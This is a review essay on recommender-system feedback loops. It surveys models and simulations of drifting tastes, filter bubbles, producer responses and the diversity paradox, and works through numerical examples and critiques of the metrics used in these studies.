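If watching changes what people like, a recommender partly creates the tastes it is meant to measure, and more trials will not show which item is best. Several groups of researchers have modelled users whose tastes, or beliefs about their own tastes, change in response to what they see. They disagree about whether exploitation narrows users' interests, mostly because they make different psychological assumptions. In other models, producers also respond, by quitting or by changing what they make.

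### Interests that feed on themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied two processes separately. In an echo chamber, a term they use more broadly than usual, a person's interest in something grows or fades because the person keeps seeing it. In a filter bubble, the range of things a person sees shrinks because of what the system selects.

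Their model follows a single user. The number μₜ(a) is the user's interest at step t in item a, which can be one video or a whole category such as cookery. At each step the system shows a few items, the user clicks or doesn't, and the user's interest in those items moves. The total change since the start is

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Jiang and colleagues call interest weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it later falls back below it, and strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given bound.

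When the system keeps showing one item forever, interest in it degenerates weakly if there is a threshold above which every showing has some chance of raising interest and below which every showing has some chance of lowering it. Strong degeneration also requires that a single showing can change interest only by a limited amount, and that once interest is very high or very low, it becomes more extreme by at least some fixed amount per showing on average.

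The weak condition is easy to meet, so we learn little about real people from it. A coin tossed forever will eventually land heads a thousand times in a row, but almost certainly not within a human lifetime. The strong condition describes something that could happen that soon. In the simulations, a user with interest μ in an item clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), and interest changes by a small step after each showing. If a click raises interest by 0.01 and a refusal lowers it by 0.01, a user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time, and interest stays the same on average. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average and takes roughly 160 showings to reach 2. By then the user clicks 88% of the time and interest is rising faster. A mild dislike deepens in the same way.

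The result depends on whether exposure reinforces interest or wears it out, as a simpler version of the model without chance makes clear:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

With k = 0.01 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.7 after 100 showings and to about 145 after 500. With k = −0.01 and b = 0.01, interest settles at 1 from any starting point, no matter how often the system shows the item.

### What exploration and new items can do

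If interests do reinforce themselves, the recommender can affect how fast they become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 steps in which a recommender showed a user five items from a catalogue of 100. A greedy recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove them towards extremes fastest, followed by Thompson sampling and then an upper confidence bound algorithm. With all three, the user soon saw almost nothing but the five items that reinforced interest most. A recommender that picked items at random avoided this narrowing, but interests still drifted slowly towards extremes.

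Exploration slowed the degeneration of users' interests but did not stop it. Adding a small amount of noise to the greedy recommender's scores sped it up, because the occasional random recommendation uncovered items that the user could become even keener on. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration.

The supply of new items also matters. In a fixed catalogue, the system must show at least one item over and over. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to the number of showings, the system can cap how often anyone sees each item. The researchers tested two growth rates over 10,000 steps, or 50,000 showings. At the slower rate, the catalogue reached 600 items, or about 83 showings per item. This stopped the drift for the random recommender and nearly stopped it for the upper confidence bound algorithm, which always tries unseen items first. Thompson sampling needed the faster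 rate of five new items per step. The greedy recommender failed at both rates because nothing in its method led it to show the new items.

A constant flow of uploads therefore offers no protection unless the system explores them. Short-lived posts may not help either. X's 48-hour limit restricts how many times each post is shown, but if the user is interested in a category, such as a sport or a political cause, new posts in that category can keep reinforcing the interest.

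### When the system chases a moving taste

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so that a user's response to one thriller doesn't help predict their response to the next. Real recommenders depend on connections between items, so Kalimeris and colleagues modelled a system that multiplies user and item vectors to get a score s, then converts s into a predicted probability that the user will like the item.

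Their main assumption is that users run slightly ahead of the prediction. If the system gives an item a positive score, the user likes it a little more than predicted, and if the score is negative, a little less. The size of the gap depends on

r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

multiplied by the room left before the probability reaches 0 or 1, and by the user's sensitivity, a number between 0 and 1. For a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62% but a true probability of 79%. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the truth 88.6%, because firm opinions hardly move.

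When the user is keener than the system predicted, the system raises the score. The user's interest then exceeds the new score too, so the predictions always remain too low. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items vary in every feature, this process can reach equilibrium only when the user has no preferences at all. If a user has even a slight preference, the vector describing their tastes moves away from that point and gets longer with every update.

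The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the user's true taste is tied to the system's latest score, which means the user is always one step ahead and never gets bored. The simulations, unlike the proof, compare recommenders that favour high scores to different degrees. The system ended up concentrating its recommendations on the 5% of items that most resembled the user's initial tastes, both on artificial data and on film ratings from the research site MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo. This happened faster when the system stuck more closely to its highest scores. But on the artificial data, sticking more closely to the highest scores also made the user's tastes change more slowly, so narrow exposure and shifting tastes do not always go together.

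The system was also good at finding rare items. Even when only one item in a thousand was of a certain type, a user who leaned towards that type got more and more of it. The personalised ranker can do this because the model gives it every item's features from the start, so it has no cold-start problem.

Kalimeris and colleagues tested a remedy at Facebook for users who get too much of one kind of material. They picked people for whom more than a quarter of recommended videos in a week contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, the company cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value for three weeks. Compared with a control group of the same size, their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Evidently the ranker had been showing these people so much of the material that it reduced engagement. But people who had never much liked the videos would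 have reacted the same way, so the experiment does not show that anyone's tastes had drifted.

Other psychological assumptions lead to quite different changes in taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) compared several. Under pure hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to things and return to their usual level of enjoyment, tastes went back to their starting point whatever the system recommended. Under operant conditioning, in which users respond to an item according to how it compares with what they have come to expect, tastes swung back and forth when the recommender was greedy. Models of changing tastes can therefore predict runaway interests, a return to the starting point or endless oscillation, and choosing among them is more a question for psychology than for computer science.

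### Users who narrow by themselves

People may also watch increasingly similar things even if their tastes don't change. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model users who do not know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. Trying it also teaches them, to a lesser degree, about similar items. At every step they choose the item they expect to enjoy most, as a greedy algorithm would.

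A viewer's choices can begin to narrow even without a recommender. Suppose there are four films: a heist film, a spy thriller and a crime comedy that both resemble it, and a costume drama that doesn't. The link is 0.5 between neighbouring films and 0.5² = 0.25 between the heist film and the drama. The viewer at first expects a value of 0 from each film, happens to start with the heist film, and enjoys it at a value of 0.5. Expectations then rise to 0.25 for the thriller and the comedy but only to 0.125 for the drama, so the viewer will watch the thriller or the comedy next.

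If the heist film disappoints, with a value of −0.5, the viewer now expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the drama. A viewer who cares only about the average tries the drama next. A cautious viewer may choose a neighbour instead, because watching the heist film has also reduced the uncertainty about films like it. Aridor and colleagues account for this caution by subtracting half the viewer's risk aversion times the variance from the expected value. The variance is 0.75 for the neighbours and 0.94 for the drama, so a viewer with a risk aversion above 4/3 prefers a neighbour to the drama.

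A recommender can break this pattern by supplying information. Each film's value has a part common to everybody and a personal part. The recommender gets the common part from other people's viewing and combines it with what the user already believes. Suppose that, in a favorable case, it shows that the drama is better than people expect, which adds 0.3 to the viewer's estimate for the drama and nothing to the others. The estimate for the drama is now 0.425, compared with 0.25, so the viewer switches to it.

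Aridor and colleagues ran this model with 200 items and 20 choices per user. Without recommendations, each user's consecutive choices tended to become more similar over time. With a recommender, users chose more varied items, though less varied than with perfect information about their own tastes. When users could learn nothing about other items from trying one, the recommender did not affect variety. The model explains an observation from MovieLens, where people's viewing narrowed even if they did not follow recommendations.

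But the recommender also gave all users the same information about the common part, which drew them towards the same items. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items that two users had both consumed by the number that either had consumed. Overlap was lowest without recommendations and highest with them, even higher than under perfect information. Each user's consumption became more diverse while users became more similar to one another, as Fleder and Hosanagar described in commerce.

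A field experiment on MovieLens supports the idea that recommendations work through beliefs. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* reports that recommendations changed what people watched more by informing them how well a film would suit them than by making them aware of it. The model is weaker in assuming that the recommender knows the common value of every item from the start, which rules out untried uploads and estimates based on 20 unlucky showings. The favourable result therefore holds for a system that has already learned about its catalogue, which a recommender without exploration may fail to do.

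### Why more variety can mean less enjoyment

The film example also shows why a diversity score is a poor measure of how well off people are. If neither of two viewers is especially cautious, the one who enjoyed the heist film goes on to the thriller and can expect a total value of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The one who didn't enjoy it moves to the costume drama and can expect −0.5 − 0.125 = −0.625. The second viewer has the more varied history because the heist film was a disappointment.

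Accordingly, in the simulations of Aridor and colleagues, among users who had no recommender and did not mind risk, those with more varied histories enjoyed themselves less. This relationship disappeared among very cautious users, who stayed close to familiar items after both good and bad experiences. When cautious users had a recommender, those with more varied histories enjoyed themselves more, because information had made distant items less risky. The same diversity score can therefore reflect either disappointment or successful discovery.

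Suppose a platform steers the happy first viewer to the drama to raise its diversity score, without telling them anything new about the film. Their expected enjoyment of the second film drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Watching the drama could still benefit them later, as in Pariser's Netflix example, but the benefit would come from what they learned, not from variety itself.

Similarity between users' choices is not inherently good or bad. If a film is excellent for nearly everyone, nearly everyone should see it, and in the model the best possible outcome includes some overlap between users. Aridor and colleagues suggest judging a recommendation by how much it improves on what the user would have done anyway. Someone who has just enjoyed an action film will probably find the sequel without help, so recommending it scores well on accuracy but adds almost nothing.

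### Learning your own tastes from bundles

In Aridor's model, users learn the exact value of each item they try. But playlists and feeds present items together, so people have to work out which ones they enjoyed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but does not know them. The consumer notices how enjoyable each bundle is and estimates how much each part contributed by least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line.

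Suppose songs by Ana and Ben are each worth 1 to a listener, who believes that Ana's are worth 0.9 and Ben's 1.2. The listener expects a playlist with one song by each to be worth 2.1, but it is worth 2.0. If the listener has no reason to blame one singer more than the other, both estimates fall, and with enough repetition they settle at 0.85 and 1.15. The total is now right, but the listener underrates Ana more than before. If the listener starts with the original estimates and the playlist has two songs by Ana for each one by Ben, the listener expects 3.0 and gets 3.0, so both mistakes can last indefinitely. Hearing each singer alone would correct them.

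A provider can deliberately choose such a bundle only if it knows the consumer's mistakes. Della Lena and colleagues also studied a provider that knows only which items the consumer has had together. They proved that its surest way to slow learning is to offer more of the combination that dominates this record, because that repeats what the consumer already knows. Its surest way to speed up learning in the next step is to offer a bundle that breaks up the usual combinations. In one example, with four goods in a chain, the consumer has 4.4 times as much information about the best-known combination as about the least-known one. Offering the dominant combination once more raises this ratio to 5.4, whereas offering a bundle that breaks the pattern lowers it to 2.8. Over a long period, no strategy speeds up learning more than offering each good by itself equally often.

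Della Lena and colleagues describe the dominant combination as a form of popularity bias, but it is dominant in one person's history. A metal fan's usual mix of bands may be unpopular with the wider public, and a chart hit might break the pattern. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against personalised repetition than against recommending generally popular items.

They also ask which bundle a monopolist would choose when consumers pay whatever they believe a bundle is worth. If the monopolist knows the consumer's tastes and cares mainly about later sales, it compares the apparent margin on a product the consumer overrates with the margin on the product that is truly best. If the overrated product's apparent margin is 5 and the best product would bring 4, the monopolist preserves the mistake. If the best product would bring 6, the monopolist helps the consumer discover it. A monopolist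 who knows nothing about tastes repeats the dominant combination if it expects consumers to be disappointed by what they learn, and departs from that combination if it expects them to be pleased. A streaming service that charges a flat fee cannot raise the price of each film to match what a viewer believes it is worth, so its incentives may be weaker or different.

### Growing tired of favourites

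Repetition can also reduce enjoyment. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, summarises a model from the *Journal of Cultural Economics* (2026) in which enjoyment of an unfamiliar style follows an upside-down U, rising as people get to know it and then falling as they tire of it. The curve goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes a related model, in which people take up something new, return to it for a while, get tired of it and drop it.

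A recommender that tests a new style too briefly can miss that a listener would come to enjoy it. In a hypothetical example, a listener gets 3 points of enjoyment from each song in an overplayed style. A new style gives only 2 points per song for the first five songs and 8 points per song after that. A platform tests the new style on two songs, correctly predicts that the listener would enjoy the next one less than another song in the overplayed style, and drops the new style. After five songs, the listener would have been 5 points behind, and the sixth would have made up the difference.

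Knight identifies two ways for a platform to go wrong. It may understand how familiarity works but judge its experiments over weeks or months, while tastes take years to form. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed quality of the item and overlook its own part in producing it. The second kind of platform plays a song until people are sick of it, records that songs of this type wear out quickly, and finds its forecast confirmed each time. It never learns that the song would have recovered with a rest. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in the model this kind of platform eventually stops exploring. It can end up alternating between a good item it has overplayed and a poor one it shows just often enough to confirm that it is poor.

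In Knight's model, moderate prediction errors made listeners better off in the long run, because the errors gave them a break from their favourites and a chance to grow to like unfamiliar styles. Large errors hurt listeners, because the recommendations then carried little information. A larger catalogue also made listeners worse off. Bayati and colleagues had found that a larger catalogue helped greedy algorithms, but in their model excellent items stay excellent however often people choose them. In Knight's model, people tire of items, and a large catalogue lets the platform rotate through more familiar material without ever trying anything else.

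Knight, like Jiang and colleagues, finds that adding noise to an accurate recommender can lead the user to new passions. Jiang and colleagues count a large change in interest as degeneration, while Knight measures the user's enjoyment. The recommender that made interests degenerate fastest in Jiang's simulations would also collect the most clicks in the long run. Calling such a change harmful requires a view of which passions are good for people, and neither model includes one.

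Knight illustrates the argument with hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling music in America and might have failed an early test on disco fans. The example makes the mechanism plausible, but we can't test how a recommender would have affected hip-hop in the 1980s. Dolan notes that the study had no human participants and that a real test would take years. The size of the benefit from noise depends on how fast people come to like new styles and tire of them, and these rates probably differ between a pop song and a genre.

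### Producers who may quit

So far the catalogue has been fixed or has grown at a set rate. But people decide whether to make a film partly by considering whether anyone will find it. Suppose a film costs $50,000 to make and has a 30% chance of being good, and a good film earns $200,000 if the recommender discovers it. If the recommender discovers every good film, the expected income is $60,000 and the film gets made. If it misses one good film in five, the expected income falls to $48,000, and nobody in this position makes a film. A fairly small failure of exploration therefore removes all of these films, including the good ones that the recommender would have found. A platform cannot detect this loss by testing its uploads, because the missing films were never uploaded.

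Producers' survival can depend on more than exploration. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov et al., 2020) studies providers that need a minimum audience to survive. It assumes the recommender already has data on how much each user values each provider. For example, there might be 100 viewers and two channels, the smaller of which needs 30 viewers a week. Twenty viewers rate the small channel 10 and the large one 2. Ten others rate the small channel 5 and the large one 6. The remaining 70 strongly prefer the large one.

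A greedy recommender sends all viewers to their favourite channel. The small channel gets 20 viewers and closes, and its fans each drop from 10 points to 2, a total loss of 160 points every week. Sending the ten indifferent viewers to the small channel would have kept it open, and they would have lost only one point each. Mladenov and colleagues propose matching users to providers this way, by looking for the set of surviving providers that gives users the most total value. They find that always choosing each user's best match performs poorly even in a simple simulated market.

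This argument against exploitation differs from the one in the bandit models. The greedy recommender here has nothing left to learn, and more exploration would not save the small channel, which needs a steady audience. Keeping the channel open also means that ten people watch something they like slightly less for the sake of twenty others. The case for doing so is weaker if the channel can survive with a smaller audience, or if its fans can find it through search and subscriptions.

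### Producers who change what they make

Producers who stay may adapt their work to the ranking. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) ask whether producers all end up making the same kind of content. They represent users and content as vectors, and the recommender shows each user the content with the highest score. Each producer chooses what to make. Its revenue grows with the number of users who see its content, and its profit is that revenue minus the cost of production.

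Whether producers make similar items or specialise depends on how much users differ and on how expensive it is to please different users with one item. Suppose half the audience wants jokes and the other half wants suspense, and a film that satisfies one half costs $1 million. If a film can satisfy both halves just as well for $1.5 million, producers have a reason to make the same hybrid. If the hybrid would cost $3 million, separate comedies and thrillers are cheaper, and producers specialise. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that specialists can also earn a profit, because they compete less directly with each other.

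So personalised exploitation does not by itself make producers alike. A popularity chart gives them a stronger reason to converge, because it shows everyone the same few films, and a film that only thriller fans love may never be among them. But the model assumes that the ranker can score each new film correctly as soon as it appears. If the ranker relies on past engagement instead, copying a successful film may be safer for producers than serving an audience the system has not yet identified.

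How much data the ranker needs therefore affects which producers it favours. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) combines a model with an experiment at Netflix in which a better recommender moved viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger group of moderately popular ones. In the model, this happens because a better system gets more out of limited data. Suppose a system estimates a viewer's chance of enjoying a title by mixing what it knows about that viewer with the title's average among all viewers. A hit has a 30% chance of pleasing any viewer, including this one. A smaller title pleases 10% of viewers, but this viewer has a 50% chance of enjoying it. If the system gives the personal evidence a weight of 40%, it estimates the smaller title's chance at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% and recommends the hit. If better use of the same data lets it raise the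 weight to 60%, the estimate rises to 34% and it recommends the smaller title.

The recommender in this example exploits without exploring in both cases. Better predictions alone make it less biased towards popular titles, and producers of moderately popular work gain an audience without having space reserved for them. A title with no viewers gains nothing, because the recommender has no personal evidence about it.

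## Simulations of the feedback loop

Models simple enough to solve on paper leave out most of what a real recommender does. Simulations can run real recommendation algorithms because researchers don't have to prove anything about them. Simulations are also appealing because platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on their users, and experiments on platforms tend to end before a feedback loop has time to develop. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) adds that real services differ in too many ways at once for a clean comparison, whereas two simulations can differ in a single feature.

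Most simulations of the feedback loop follow the same steps:

1. The researchers create users and items, either by drawing tastes at random or by starting from the records of a real service.
2. They train a recommender on the starting data.
3. The recommender makes suggestions to each simulated user, and a choice rule determines what the user consumes.
4. The program adds these choices to the data and retrains the recommender.
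5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually between 20 and 100 times, while the researchers track how consumption changes.

The researchers have to assume the choice rule that stands in for human behaviour. Nearly all the recommenders in these studies exploit without exploring. Some are popularity charts and others are personalised rankers, so the studies are more useful for comparing those two types than for estimating what deliberate exploration would add.

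### Early simulations

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar began with a two-product model that can be solved exactly. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more. Suppose customers would choose product W 70% of the time on their own, but accept the suggestion half the time. While W leads, its share of new sales is 0.5 × 70% + 50% = 85%. If its rival gets ahead, W's share is only 35%, so the rival tends to keep its lead. When the two start level, the rival has a 27% chance of becoming the permanent leader, although most customers prefer W. Early luck can decide the winner, as in the bandit models, but this recommender uses only sales counts and has no data on whether customers enjoyed the product.

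Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation places 50 consumers and 50 products on a map, where a shorter distance means a better match. Consumers know many of the mainstream products near the centre and a few products close to their own tastes. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Fleder and Hosanagar ran 50 rounds without a recommender and 50 rounds with one, on 1,000 different maps.

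The basic recommender found the customers most similar to each consumer and suggested what that group had bought most. The Gini coefficient of sales rose from 0.72 to 0.81, and the average number of different products each person bought fell from 1.67 to 1.47. Another version divided each product's sales within the group by its sales to everyone, which put hits at a disadvantage. With this version, people bought 1.83 different products on average, but the Gini coefficient still rose slightly, to 0.74, because people often discovered the same products as everybody else. Researchers now call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox.

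The paradox appeared only in the version that penalised hits, and it depended on the basis of comparison and on consumers' psychology. A list of the five bestsellers produced a Gini of 0.85, so replacing that list with either personalised recommender would spread sales more evenly. When recommendations only informed people and did not make the product more tempting, the version that penalised hits lowered the Gini by 1.4%. It also lowered the Gini when consumers had a strong desire for variety.

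Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked what happens when a recommender trains on choices that recommendations have already influenced. Such data are confounded, meaning that they mix what people like with what the system put in front of them. In each round, each of 100 users picks the item with the highest value of

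known appeal × rank^(−0.8)

and never picks the same item twice. A user chooses the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if it appeals to them more than 6.3 times as much.

Chaney and colleagues compared a popularity chart, three personalised recommenders, random recommendations and an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes. They paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in what the two consumed with the overlap under ideal recommendations. They used the ideal recommender as the baseline because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same things.

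When the program trained each recommender only once, after 50 rounds, users' choices became slightly more similar than ideal and then returned to the ideal level. When it began training after ten rounds and retrained in every round, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their partner's. This does not prove that the similarity caused the loss, because a recommender that misjudges someone's tastes could cause both.

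Winecoff, Sun and colleagues rebuilt this simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) and found that the result depends on how researchers pair users. Chaney and colleagues had paired users who were similar according to the recommender, so the pairs could change with each retraining. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead. This changed one line of code among hundreds and reversed the conclusion for two of the personalised recommenders, which made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

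Both methods are reasonable. The difference probably arises because a recommender that judges similarity by past choices will pair people who have already chosen the same things. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still made them more alike than the ideal did. The popularity chart had the largest effect. Their evidence that recommenders make the whole population more alike is therefore stronger than their evidence about people with similar tastes.

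In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated the loop using about a million real MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, users picked from their recommendations, favouring the top of the list, and the program added an estimated rating to their records. With a popularity chart and with two personalised recommenders, the recommended films became more popular on average and covered less of the catalogue. Women had given about a quarter of the ratings, and their records moved further than men's from their initial mix of genres, towards that of the whole population, which men dominated. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the users' underlying tastes stayed the same as their records changed.

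Some of this result is simple arithmetic, because if recommended films are more popular than the average film in the data, adding them raises the average, and the next recommendations start from a higher level. New data in this simulation come only from recommendations, not from search or friends, so nothing counteracts the rise. The study has no run without a recommender, so its results don't separate the recommender's effect from what would have happened anyway.

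A single setting can decide whether the loop concentrates demand or spreads it. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, used a recommender that suggests films similar to those a user has already seen. It measures similarity as

shared viewers / (viewers of film A × viewers of film B)^θ

Suppose a user has seen a film with 50 viewers. Of those viewers, 40 also saw a hit that 400 people have seen, and 10 also saw a small film that 20 people have seen. With θ = 0, the score is the number of shared viewers, so the hit ranks higher, by 40 to 10. With θ = 1, that number is divided by the product of the two films' audiences, so the small film ranks higher, by 0.01 to 0.002. In simulations on MovieLens data where users always followed the recommendations, θ = 0 raised the Gini coefficient from 0.67 to 0.88, while θ = 1 lowered it to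 0.31 but was less accurate.

Zeng and colleagues also found that concentration is easier to create than to undo. Changing θ from 1 to 0 restored the full concentration, but the opposite change reversed only part of it. The program replaces each user's oldest choices with new ones, so a neglected film can lose all its data, and the recommender then cannot find it again.

### Two simulated years at Amazon and Last.fm

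In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) asked whether the paradox persists when the loop runs for a long time. They used the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The items are broad. The 9,254 Last.fm items are artists, and the 1,448 Amazon items appear to be product categories such as coffee and electrical outlets, so trying an unknown brand of coffee would not count as a discovery.

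The program trains and tests the recommender on the first six months of records. It then simulates 24 months, in which each user makes as many choices each day as they did in reality. For each choice, the user takes one of the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, favouring items with high scores. Otherwise, the user chooses independently from candidates, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own most frequent choices, and 20% are new to the user. At the end of each month, the program retrains the recommender on the data so far. The researchers tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

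On Amazon, demand generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, which analyses the network of who bought what, the collective Gini after 24 months was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In the accuracy tests before the simulation, SpectralCF had recommended only about 25 items, or 1.7% of the total, so it worked much like a popularity chart even though it was designed to personalise. The two other recommenders with very low coverage, BPR and DCN-V2, also concentrated demand sharply. With all three, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases.

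ItemKNN, which recommends items that people often buy with a user's past purchases, had covered 61% of the items. Under full adoption, it also increased sales of the most popular items but sent some demand to mid-ranked and niche ones.

The most accurate recommender on Amazon, SGL, covered 71% of the items, so the fact that ItemKNN was among the least accurate there does not mean that platforms have to choose between accuracy and variety. Using other data, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, found the opposite pattern, with the most accurate algorithms covering relatively little of the catalogue. Together, the two studies do not show a general trade-off.

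On Last.fm, the adoption rate made little difference to collective diversity. ItemKNN brought niche artists some new listeners, while SpectralCF barely changed how many listeners each artist had and mainly affected how often people played artists they already knew.

### Does the loop narrow what individuals consume?

Barlacchi and colleagues measured individual diversity with a Gini coefficient for each user's consumed items, where a higher value means less even consumption. At any given adoption rate, the average individual Gini rose from month to month, which suggests that recommendations make individual consumption less diverse. At the end of the 24 months, however, it was lower at high adoption rates than at low ones, which suggests the opposite. This difference was large on Last.fm and smaller on Amazon, where some recommenders showed little change. The researchers concluded that the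 apparent gain in diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

Four months earlier, largely the same team had concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) that the loop increases individual diversity. That study used a similar simulation of Amazon but compared adoption rates only at the end of the simulation. It found that the gain came from medium and heavy buyers, while the diversity of the lightest tenth of buyers barely changed.

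A serious problem with the newer conclusion is that the individual Gini also rises at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows recommendations. In an invented example, it rises from 0.40 to 0.55 without recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.45 with full adoption. Consumption becomes less even in both cases. But the recommender's effect is the difference between the cases, and the Gini is 0.10 lower with the recommender at both the start and the end, which means consumption is more even. The study's curves broadly resemble this example, since the adoption rate mainly affects the starting level and the later rise is similar at every rate. The decline in evenness over time therefore cannot be attributed to the recommender alone.

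The rule for independent choices may explain some of the decline. A user's chance of picking an item from the candidates rises with

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here s is the total number of times all users have consumed the item, G is the user's own Gini, and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. The user's average number of interactions, c, is the same for every item, so it does not affect which one the user picks. The formula does not include a taste for one kind of item over another.

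If we leave out the rarity bonus and the noise, and set the randomness parameter to 1, a user with a G of 0.5 is 9.5 times as likely to pick an item with 1,000 past purchases as one with 10. For a user with a G of 0.7, the ratio is more than 23. Users with more uneven consumption are drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make their consumption even more uneven. Their own past favourites also make up much of the candidate set. The choice rule therefore creates a feedback loop even when nobody uses the recommender.

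The way the study measures individual diversity could also produce a decline. If a shopper buys coffee every month, along with one product they have never bought before, the Gini of their purchase history is 0 after the first month, 0.25 after three months and 0.46 after 24. It rises because the count for coffee grows every month while the count for each other product stays at one. By this measure the shopper has become much less diverse, although their habits never changed. Someone who only alternates between two products keeps a Gini close to 0, which counts as nearly perfect diversity.

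The individual Gini measures how evenly people spread their consumption over items they have already tried, so it is a weak measure of whether they find new ones. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the lower Gini under SpectralCF on Last.fm to people redistributing their attention among familiar items. Similarly, a higher Gini doesn't necessarily mean that people find fewer new items. Counting the new items each user tries per month would be a better test of discovery. Fleder and Hosanagar's count of different products is closer to such a count, because it compares two periods of equal length.

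It would also help to separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of the loop. Comparing adoption rates of 1 and 0 measures the recommender's total effect, including any it would have if it were never retrained. Researchers could isolate the loop by comparing a recommender that retrains every month with one that trains only once, at the same adoption rate. Chaney and colleagues came close to this, but their two versions also had start-up periods of different lengths.

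The evidence that recommenders reduce collective diversity is stronger. On Amazon, higher adoption made the collective Gini rise faster at first, before the increase slowed. The recommender therefore affected both the level of demand and how it changed over time.

### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Even when the comparison is sound, a recommender can look good on one sensible metric and bad on another. Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 100 rounds. Each item has a quality, which everyone values, and a genre, which is a number. A user's enjoyment is the item's quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre, but users have only rough estimates of both. Three of the recommenders use past consumption. One shows how many people have consumed each item, another shows a count that gives more weight to similar users, and the third shows both.

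All three drew users towards the middle of the range of genres, where most people's tastes lay and consumption was therefore highest. The variety within each person's consumption hardly changed on average. Suppose the variance between users' average genres falls from 8 to 4, while the average variance within a user's consumption stays at 4. The filter bubble effect, which is the first number divided by the second, falls from 2 to 1. Anwar and colleagues define homogeneity as

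1 / √(variance between users² + variance within users²)

which rises from 0.11 to 0.18. One researcher could report that the recommender halved the filter bubble effect, and another that it made consumption much more homogeneous. Both would be right, although the average person's consumption would be no more varied than before.

The average also hides differences between users. In the simulation, recommendations widened the range of genres consumed by users with unusual tastes, because popular items differed from what they usually chose. Users with mainstream tastes already consumed similar items, and recommendations narrowed their range.

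The filter bubble measure can rise even when a recommender broadens people's consumption. Anwar and colleagues designed a recommender that favours good items in unusual genres. Users with mainstream tastes tried items on both sides of the middle, while those with unusual tastes stayed close to their favourites. Variance rose both within and between users, but proportionally more between them, so the measured filter bubble effect became stronger. Users enjoyed what they consumed about as much as they did without recommendations. A perfect recommender, which revealed every item's true quality and genre, also strengthened the effect. Users could now find excellent items close to their own tastes, so a stronger filter bubble by this measure can be a sign that people are getting what they want.

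A different design made the most popular items within each genre stand out to all users. It widened each person's range of items and made users more similar to one another, which might suit a news service that wants its readers to share some common ground. Anwar and colleagues suggest deciding case by case how strong the filter bubble effect should be, rather than minimizing or maximizing it.

Winecoff and colleagues found four earlier simulations, by the teams of Aridor, Jiang, Chaney and Mansoury, hard to compare because they measured different things. Aridor's team mainly measured the distance between one person's consecutive choices, and Jiang's used a different measure of change within one person. Chaney's team measured the overlap between two people's choices, and Mansoury's tracked changes in the mix of genres. Their conclusions about what causes filter bubbles seem to conflict, but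 with such different measures we cannot tell whether they do. When Aridor's team also measured the overlap between users, they found, as Chaney's team had, that recommendations increased it. The clearest agreement between these studies is therefore that recommenders make users more alike, not that they narrow what each user consumes.

### What the simulated users can and cannot do

The trend towards concentration appears across different algorithms and datasets. Holzleitner and colleagues ran eight personalised recommenders and a popularity chart on four datasets for about 50 rounds, and collective diversity eventually fell in nearly every case. One exception was the neural recommender NeuMF, which steadily increased collective diversity on a small film dataset.

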